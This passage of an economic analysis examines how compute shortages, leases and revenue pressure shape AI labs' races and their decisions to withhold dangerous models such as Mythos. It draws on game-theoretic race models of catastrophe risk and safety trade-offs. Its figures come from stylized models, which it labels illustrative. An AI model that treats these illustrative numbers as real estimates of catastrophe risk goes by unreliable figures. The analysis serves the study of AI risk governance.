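or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. Teams are therefore less careful when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, or when skill matters less compared with cutting corners. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins and chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

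| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race turns out to be safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own precautions. More teams usually make the race more dangerous. But if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak team wins by taking big risks.

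### What a compute limit changes in the race

A shortage can reduce the number of teams able to compete. Second Thoughts counted only five companies that had been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model costs, and considered two of them front-runners in mid-2026. That assessment was soon out of date, because Google's Gemini 4 was among the strongest public models by December. Still, chips can move from weaker competitors to stronger ones, as they did when SpaceX handed Colossus 1 to Anthropic. In the table, going from five teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 83 to 67 percent when enmity is high and capabilities are public.

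Scarcity can also widen or narrow the leader's advantage. Suppose enmity is 1 and capability rises with the square root of research compute, much as Gan assumes for the pace of research. If the leader has 100 chips and the follower has 36, the leader's advantage is 0.4 on the race's scale.

| What the shortage does | Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 60% |
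| Halves both labs' chips | 0.28 | 72% |
| Halves only the follower's chips | 0.58 | 42% |

A compute shortage that affects all labs equally narrows the gap between them and makes the leader less careful. A shortage that spares the leader, perhaps because the leader signed better contracts, has the opposite effect.

Labs also gain more from cutting corners when safeguards use scarce chips. If safeguards use a sixth of a lab's chips, dropping them leaves a fifth more chips for everything else, which would speed up research by about 10 percent under the square-root assumption. This works like a lower μ in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because the lab can make up for lacking skill by taking risks.

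### Race models that include compute

Newer models treat compute as something labs buy or divide up. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, labs buy compute and split it between performance and safety. Performance grows with compute to the power β, and safety grows with compute to the power α but falls as performance rises, at a rate θ. For identical labs, more expensive compute reduces the chance of disaster only if

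θ > α ÷ β

If both powers are one half, the threshold for θ is 1. Suppose a price rise makes every lab halve its compute without changing how it divides it. Performance falls by 29 percent whatever θ is. If θ is 2, a lab's odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 41 percent, because weaker systems are much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds worsen by 16 percent, because the lab loses more from doing less safety work than it gains from having a weaker system. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does, so nobody can yet say which case applies.

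In the same model, a modest discount on compute for one lab can make a disaster more likely, but a very large discount makes it extremely unlikely, because the favoured lab is so far ahead that it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A shortage that leaves two labs nearly equal is therefore riskier than one that leaves a single lab far in front, though the model leaves out the dangers that a dominant lab would itself create.

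Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and less to safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, and it raises the danger when the number of firms is above a critical value. In that case, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. When there are fewer firms, extra resources can make the race safer by leaving room for both speed and safety. A chip shortage might therefore make a crowded industry safer and a concentrated one more dangerous.

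*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers compute in the most detail. In its model, each lab chooses what share of its chips to spend on capability research during a "takeoff", the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that arrive earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

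Slowing down gives safety researchers more time, which reduces the danger. A lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduction makes up for what it loses by waiting. With three labs deciding separately, each requires a reduction of 8.3 percentage points in cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger. If one rule bound them all, 0.25 points would be enough. Labs deciding separately require more because a lab that delays alone may lose the prize to a rival, and because each bears only a third of the danger its speed creates.

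| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and 75 percent from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to them, so these figures are not estimates of the real danger. The model also assumes that each lab keeps its own compute when the number of labs changes. In a real shortage, the remaining labs would probably acquire the chips of a lab that dropped out. If two labs each gained 50 percent more compute, they would do research about 22 percent faster at the same shares, which would cancel some of the benefit of having fewer competitors. The labs' payoffs also leave out revenue from customers,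 which a real lab needs to pay for its chips. Because of this omission, four labs in the model would spend everything except their 5 percent for safety on research.

Gan's condition for how rivals react to one lab's restraint also depends on the number of labs. If one of several equal labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too, provided that

prize ÷ value of a lab without the prize > *n* × (*n* − 2)

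where *n* is again the number of labs. With two labs, the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs, the prize has to be worth more than three times as much as a lab without it, and with four labs, more than eight times as much. If it is smaller, the rivals speed up. A shortage that leaves only two serious competitors could therefore make one lab's caution contagious, though Gan finds that a single lab's restraint still achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

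The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but does not limit the pace of research, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. Requiring more safety work helps, but labs offset part of the benefit by going faster. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the three racing labs increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent.

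### Whether labs can see each other's progress

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safer when competitors know less about each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, and both face a growing risk of disaster when the leading system gets ahead of what safety research can handle. The firms race if the risk is low and pace themselves if it is high, pausing when necessary to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

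Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model. A longer gap between building and deploying lets the firm gain a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking away more tempting.

The two papers disagree because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep reacting to each other. The second assumption is closer to labs that release models every few months. If labs do react to each other, withholding a model may also make rivals speed up. A lab may keep a strong model internal for six months out of caution, but its rivals can't tell how much progress it has made and may worry that it is far ahead.

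In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing more likely. A chip shortage would have a similar effect if it slowed capability research more than safety research. But the shortage would also delay the rewards of progress, and firms that care less about the distant future are more likely to race.

### Open-weight models and other people's chips

An open-weight model weakens the protection that a shortage gives a cautious lab. Other companies can host the model, so *S* includes the spare capacity of everyone with suitable hardware.

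When Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers for Kimi K3 in July 2026, it planned to publish the model's parameters about a week later, according to Shen. Customers it turned away could then look for another host. They would still need a data centre, since K3 would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory if each parameter took as much space as in Kimi K2.6.

During an industry-wide shortage, hosts of open-weight models compete with everyone else for the same chips, so they may have little spare capacity too. By late 2026, though, the rental market had eased. Suppose all the rival labs in the earlier example are full, but cloud companies have 12 spare hours. If only six of the 15 customers who want to leave would settle for an open-weight model, those six can leave, and withholding costs the lab with a full fleet $120 instead of $60.

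Evidence conflicts on how many customers would settle for an open-weight model. Second Thoughts found in the spring that Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones, had not won a large share of the market and that even Chinese companies often used American models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that by the end of June, use of open-weight Chinese models had surged on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, and that several were among its most used. OpenRouter's customers can change models easily and many want to cut costs, so they are probably more willing to switch than a typical large company.

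Publishing models could also slow the race. In an ideal case Gan considers, every lab publishes all its research findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead and all of them slow down as much as they would under a common rule. Real open-weight releases fall well short of this because they come late and labs keep much of their research private. Gan's model also leaves out the help that published findings give foreign competitors.

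### Chinese labs with few chips and strong models

American labs often justify moving quickly by pointing to China, where labs have strong models but far less computing power. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. The comparison covers two sites and doesn't measure either country's total capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

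The constraint has eased slightly since then. In December the Chinese lab DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Domestic chips can evidently support a real service, but there is no sign yet that China has enough of them to serve a large part of the world.

The Chinese labs are much closer in the quality of their models. In early May, Amodei guessed that Chinese models would take six to 12 months to match Mythos's hacking abilities. On 29 June, Axios reported that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models in two cybersecurity evaluations. If the comparison included Mythos, Amodei's estimate was much too long. A few weeks later, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks, including one for web page design.

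Benchmarks may overstate how capable these models are. Second Thoughts put the real gap in the spring at about eight months, longer than the usual estimate of three to six, because Chinese models tended to do better on tests than in everyday use. American labs have also released stronger models since June. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind overall, so the lower end of Amodei's range was a reasonable guess for general ability but probably not for hacking.

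China's compute shortage protects an American lab's revenue much better than it protects security if the lab withholds a model. Chinese labs can't take many customers while their data centres are full. But an attacker needs few chips, and anyone can get an open-weight model. Withholding an American model can therefore delay cyberattacks only until a similar open-weight Chinese model appears, even if its developer can serve hardly anyone.

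That date may depend on what American labs release. According to Second Thoughts, Chinese developers rely heavily on American models, partly by training on their answers, and might slow down if OpenAI and Anthropic did. If so, withholding a model also delays its imitators. The argument is weaker for hacking, because Chinese systems appear to have caught up quickly while few people had access to Mythos.

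Governments can also make the competition uneven. The limits that the White House sought on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June did not apply to Chinese labs, and its former adviser David Sacks warned that such restrictions put America's lead at risk. The two countries may not slow down even if they know that they face the same catastrophe. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models a contest in which each country fears that the other will move first, to explain why both are speeding up investment despite acknowledging the danger.

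### When scarcity calms the race and when it intensifies it

Anthropic's results offer some support for the view that scarcity eases competitive pressure. The company kept Mythos from the public for most of the second quarter of 2026, yet its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Evidently few customers left because they couldn't have its best model, so Anthropic could withstand the pressure to release it. Rivals' lack of spare compute may have helped, but OpenAI claimed to have more capacity than Anthropic, so a likelier reason is that customers were satisfied with Opus.

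On the opposite view, scarcity gives labs a reason to release models. Second Thoughts describes a feedback loop in which success brings OpenAI and Anthropic investment, customers and talented staff, which lead to more success. During a shortage, every chip one lab buys is unavailable to its rivals, so if an impressive release helps a lab raise the money for its next data centre, a lab that holds back may lose future chips as well as present customers.

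The size of that loss depends on how quickly a lab can use money to get more chips. A lab that can lease an existing cluster within weeks, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, can use the revenue from one model to help build the next. If new chips take two years to arrive and nobody will sublet existing ones, this month's revenue can't affect the next few models, and the lab gives up less by waiting. Labs therefore lose least by withholding models when every lab with a comparable model has no spare compute and can't expand soon.

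A compute shortage slows competition in research if it shuts some labs out of the race or leaves one far enough ahead to be careful. If several labs remain close together, each has a strong reason to move chips from serving customers to research, and withholding a model helps it do so without being noticed.

By December 2026, falling compute rents and looser usage limits suggested that labs had more capacity to serve each other's customers than in the spring. A lab that withheld a model therefore probably stood to lose more business to its rivals than before. But the largest connected clusters, which matter most for training, were still scarce, so labs had little reason to compete less fiercely for them.

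## What happens when new capacity arrives

A lab that withholds a model only because its chips are busy may release it when the next data centre opens. Labs order chips a year or more ahead, often under take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay whether or not they use the chips. Leaving installed chips idle therefore saves little except electricity.

### How a signed contract changes the decision

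Suppose the lab with the premium model has no spare chips and could lease 30 more chip-hours a day at $2.40 each. Before it signs the lease, withholding the model would save both the lease price and the $0.50 running cost, so withholding costs 30 × ($6 − $2.90) = $93 a day. After it signs, it owes the lease payments either way, so withholding costs 30 × ($6 − $0.50) = $165 a day. If the lab expects release to cause $100 of harm a day, it would not lease chips for the model, but it would release the model if it had already leased them.

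Labs order chips long before they know how dangerous the models they will run on them will be. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, much of which it owes regardless of use. Many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, they had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future service. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, in the 12 months after September. Even if all the contracted revenue arrived in those months, it would cover only about 15 percent of those payments.

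Some contracts are easier to leave. Anthropic's $1.25-billion-a-month agreement with SpaceX runs until May 2029, but either company can end it on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic is therefore committed to only about three months of payments at any time, or $3.75 billion. If a lab can soon return its chips, withholding a model costs it closer to $93 than to $165.

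### From a full fleet to spare chips and back

Suppose a lab has 100 GPU-hours a day, uses them all for work that earns $4 each, and then receives enough new chips to double its capacity. Demand for that work then grows until it uses all the new capacity.

| Period | Capacity | Hours of existing work | Spare hours | Cost of withholding the premium model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fleet | 100 | 100 | 0 | $60 |
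| New chips arrive | 200 | 120 | 80 | $165 |
| Demand is catching up | 200 | 185 | 15 | $112.50 |
| Fleet is full again | 200 | 200 | 0 | $60 |

If the expected harm is $100, the lab withholds the model at first and releases it when the chips arrive. It would withhold the model again in the last period, but by then customers have built products on it and attackers may have used it, so a brief period of spare capacity can end a restriction permanently.

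How long that period lasts depends on demand. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 percent in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If demand for chip time grew 144 percent a quarter, it would fill a doubled fleet in a little over two months. At 47 percent, it would take about five and a half months, and at 10 percent, nearly two years. Withholding a model therefore stays expensive for longer when demand grows more slowly.

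Chips often arrive in stages, so fewer sit idle at once. Lenders are paying for one large group of Anthropic's chips in about 16 instalments over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. Capacity can also grow without new chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. Deliveries can also be late. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic and compete with it, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own needs first, as Forlini notes.

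### When research fills the new chips

A lab can use new chips for research until customers need them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei described a simplified lab that pays $100 billion a year for compute. It plans to use half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, research gets more chips and profit falls, while higher demand has the opposite effect. In this account, profit depends largely on whether the lab predicted demand correctly when it ordered the compute.

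A lab with useful research to do is therefore less desperate to fill its chips with customers. But each extra hour of research is worth less than the one before, so the cost of keeping a model internal still rises. The lab in the earlier research example shows how much:

| Hours the lab has | Research hours if it keeps the model internal | Cost of not releasing the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | $90 |
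| 200 | 113 | $290 |
| 370 | 150 | $570 |

Withholding a model costs more than three times as much with 200 hours of compute as with 100, even though every chip is still busy. A lab can therefore lose much of its financial reason for restraint while all its chips are still in use.

### How today's revenue pays for tomorrow's chips

Amodei said labs don't spend all their compute on training because they need revenue. Without it, "they couldn't raise money, they couldn't do compute deals", and they would have no compute the next year. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief describes the same loop, in which growth pays for research, infrastructure and safety, and better technology then brings more growth (Friar, 2026).

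Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic borrowed against revenue it did not yet have. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion building programme. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for it, more than five times that revenue. About $34.5 billion of the loans pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into service, has promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75 percent interest, while the remaining $4.5 billion, which has no Broadcom support and is repaid last, pays 8.5 percent.

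Suppose each dollar of revenue a lab gives up today also costs it 50 cents later, because it can finance fewer chips. With a full fleet, withholding the premium model loses $60 of revenue, so the total cost rises from $60 to $90. With spare chips, it loses $180 of revenue, and the total cost rises from $165 to $255. The lost financing therefore adds more to the pressure to deploy after new chips arrive, when it raises the cost of withholding by $90 instead of $30.

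Anthropic's experience suggests that the loop is weak for a lab with plenty of money. In the months after it withheld Mythos, it signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. It also began Anthropic Direct, a programme of dedicated data centres with $125.2 billion of rent over five years. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice its obligations for the next year. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to limit the leading labs soon.

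Lenders can change their minds quickly. Shares in the data-centre company CoreWeave fell 15.5 percent on 14 October, and yields on some of its bonds rose above 15 percent, according to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*. Rising interest rates were the immediate cause. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, thinks Anthropic's slower growth probably contributed. Another data-centre company, Lambda, still obtained a $1 billion loan, and Patience argues that lenders now look for a creditworthy customer behind each contract. If a lab's revenue disappoints, its suppliers could find it harder to borrow, even if the lab itself has cash.

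### Why Anthropic ordered cautiously and OpenAI ordered early

A lab that never runs short of chips has probably bought too many. An extra hour of capacity costs $2.40 whether or not anyone uses it, and earns $3.50 above running costs if a customer pays $4. The lab should order it only if the chance of selling it exceeds 2.40 ÷ 3.50, or 69 percent, so it should expect to be short of chips most of the time. If an hour brings in $11 of revenue, in the middle of the range that Tunguz's figures imply for Anthropic, the threshold falls to 23 percent, so a lab that earns more per chip should order more and run short less often.

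This rule leaves out the risk of bankruptcy, which was Amodei's main concern. He said data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic had to order compute for 2027 before it knew what it would earn. Its annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. By the end of 2027, that would reach $1 trillion if it kept growing tenfold a year, but only $250 billion if it grew fivefold. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of compute a year, it would fail even if revenue reached $800 billion. Amodei therefore accepted that Anthropic might be unable to serve all its customers, and relied on good margins and business customers to absorb smaller mistakes.

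OpenAI argued that this caution was a mistake. According to Ojha in *The Compute Crunch*, a leaked memo from OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, called Anthropic's failure to secure enough compute a "strategic misstep" and blamed the shortfall for usage limits and poor reliability. Ojha distrusts leaks that flatter their source so neatly but accepts the memo's main point. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Kim also thought that Altman increasingly looked right. In April, however, Axios linked OpenAI's heavy spending to weaker demand for its shares.

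| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | $50 billion planned for 2026 |
| Growth in spending | About 4 times a year | About 3 times a year |
| Reported compute commitments, September 2026 | $517 billion | $750 billion |
| Capacity | 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027, by OpenAI's estimate | 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, at least 10 forecast for 2027, 30 planned by 2030 |

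The growth rates and Anthropic's spending come from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which puts Anthropic's 2023 compute bill at just $433 million. The commitments come from Parekh's comparison. OpenAI's planned spending and its 2027 forecast come from Epoch AI, and the other future capacities come from the investor memo that Ojha describes. OpenAI has a motive to make its rival look small, and The Decoder notes that much about OpenAI's own deals remains unclear.

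Later events partly supported both sides. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion by May, far ahead of a tenfold pace, and the company ran short of chips. Growth then slowed to 47 percent a quarter, which is 4.7-fold over a year and close to the rate Amodei had feared. By November, Anthropic no longer looked like a cautious buyer. An amended filing listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, half of them due before the end of 2030. That total includes leases and some non-compute spending, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's $750 billion.

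A lab that orders chips early will have spare ones more often, so withholding a model should cost it more. But OpenAI's shortage in September shows that even a lab with large orders can run out of spare chips again when a new model is popular enough.

### What followed Anthropic's new capacity

The clearest effect of new chips was on usage limits. On 6 May 2026, the day it announced the SpaceX deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code for most paying plans. It also ended the peak-hour reductions for individual subscribers and raised the API limits for its Opus models. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the changes to the SpaceX deal and other recent compute deals. Anthropic would have struggled to double the limits without more chips, though it may have been responding to complaints and competition and presenting that response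 as good news.

Price changes are harder to connect with capacity. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Pressure from rivals and models that cost less to run probably explain these cuts better than spare chips do, because Anthropic paid extra for more chips in the same quarter. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, or 58 percent of revenue, up from 48 percent. That included $5 billion of short-term commitments, at prices well above those in multi-year deals.

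Fable 5 also came out soon after new capacity arrived, but safeguards, government clearance and competition explain access to it at least as well as the added chips do. More chips probably made a wide launch easier, but Anthropic still didn't sell the unguarded Mythos models to everyone. So far, new capacity has clearly let existing customers make more use of models they already had, but its effect on the release of dangerous models is uncertain.

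The third-quarter spending also suggests that Anthropic did not yet have spare chips. A lab that pays a premium for short-term compute must value another hour of it at or above that price. If the looser limits and falling rents of late 2026 mark the start of a period of spare chips, Anthropic's restraint has only recently faced a real test.

### OpenAI's flat revenue as a test

OpenAI may face that test sooner. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. At that rate, its planned compute spending for 2026 equals a full year of revenue, and its reported commitments equal 15 years of revenue. A lab in this position has strong reasons to release anything that might sell.

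OpenAI widened access in those two months by doubling the limits on its Pro plans and releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. Both steps are consistent with financial pressure, but customers' complaints explain the higher limits about as well, and OpenAI may have released Astra because it was a better model. Existing subscribers also pay no more when their limits rise, so that change may have added little revenue.

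OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the company can resist the pressure, but the timing weakens this evidence. The news came in late September, just as the flat period began, and many people still believed that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $70 billion. The company's managers presumably knew it was not. A stronger test would come if another model failed OpenAI's standards after months of flat revenue, when the company had new data centres to fill.

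### Promises made while withholding is cheap

During a shortage, a lab could promise to keep withholding its premium model after new chips arrive. With $100 of expected harm and a full fleet, it would withhold the model anyway, so the promise costs it nothing that day. Once the chips arrive, it would gain $65 a day by breaking the promise. It will keep the promise only if fines, lost contracts or a damaged reputation would cost it more than that. A lab that anticipates these future losses may want something in return for signing, such as the same promise from its rivals.

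A lab that withholds a model should promise to wait for a condition that more chips can't satisfy, such as the model's safeguards passing a named test. If the lab promises only to wait until it can serve the model, the promise ends with the shortage. A promise based on a test would still hold, provided that the lab writes down the test before the chips arrive and someone else judges the result. Anthropic had not published such a threshold for hacking when it withheld Mythos.

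A compute lease that the lab can cancel can also help. If it costs $3 an hour, compared with $2.40 for one the lab can't cancel, the 30 hours cost an extra $18 a day. But withholding the premium model then costs only $75, because the lab can hand the chips back, so it would still withhold the model if the expected harm were $100. A right to sublet works in much the same way, but it is worth least when many labs have spare chips and rents are low. Anthropic is moving toward long leases instead, because they are cheaper than short-term compute.

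Suppliers could also enforce restraint. Elon Musk said SpaceX reserved the right to take back its chips if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, according to Engadget's *Anthropic is doubling Claude Code rate limits after deal with SpaceX*. The 90-day clause would let SpaceX withdraw for that reason or any other. But SpaceX also develops rival models, so it might withdraw the chips for competitive reasons and call it a safety measure.

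Some of Anthropic's commitments don't depend on how many chips it has. It says it plans to bring in outside evaluators, who would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and would check safety practices, report incidents, and monitor compute. Their reports can't block a release, but they would make it harder for Anthropic to relax a restriction quietly.

The company's legal structure is also meant to last. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose most of the board, although Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. These rules don't specify when the board must withhold a model. The same filing says that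 Anthropic must expand its revenue rapidly to pay for the compute it has ordered, so a board deciding whether to release a dangerous model in 2028 will have to weigh the public benefit against leases signed in 2026.
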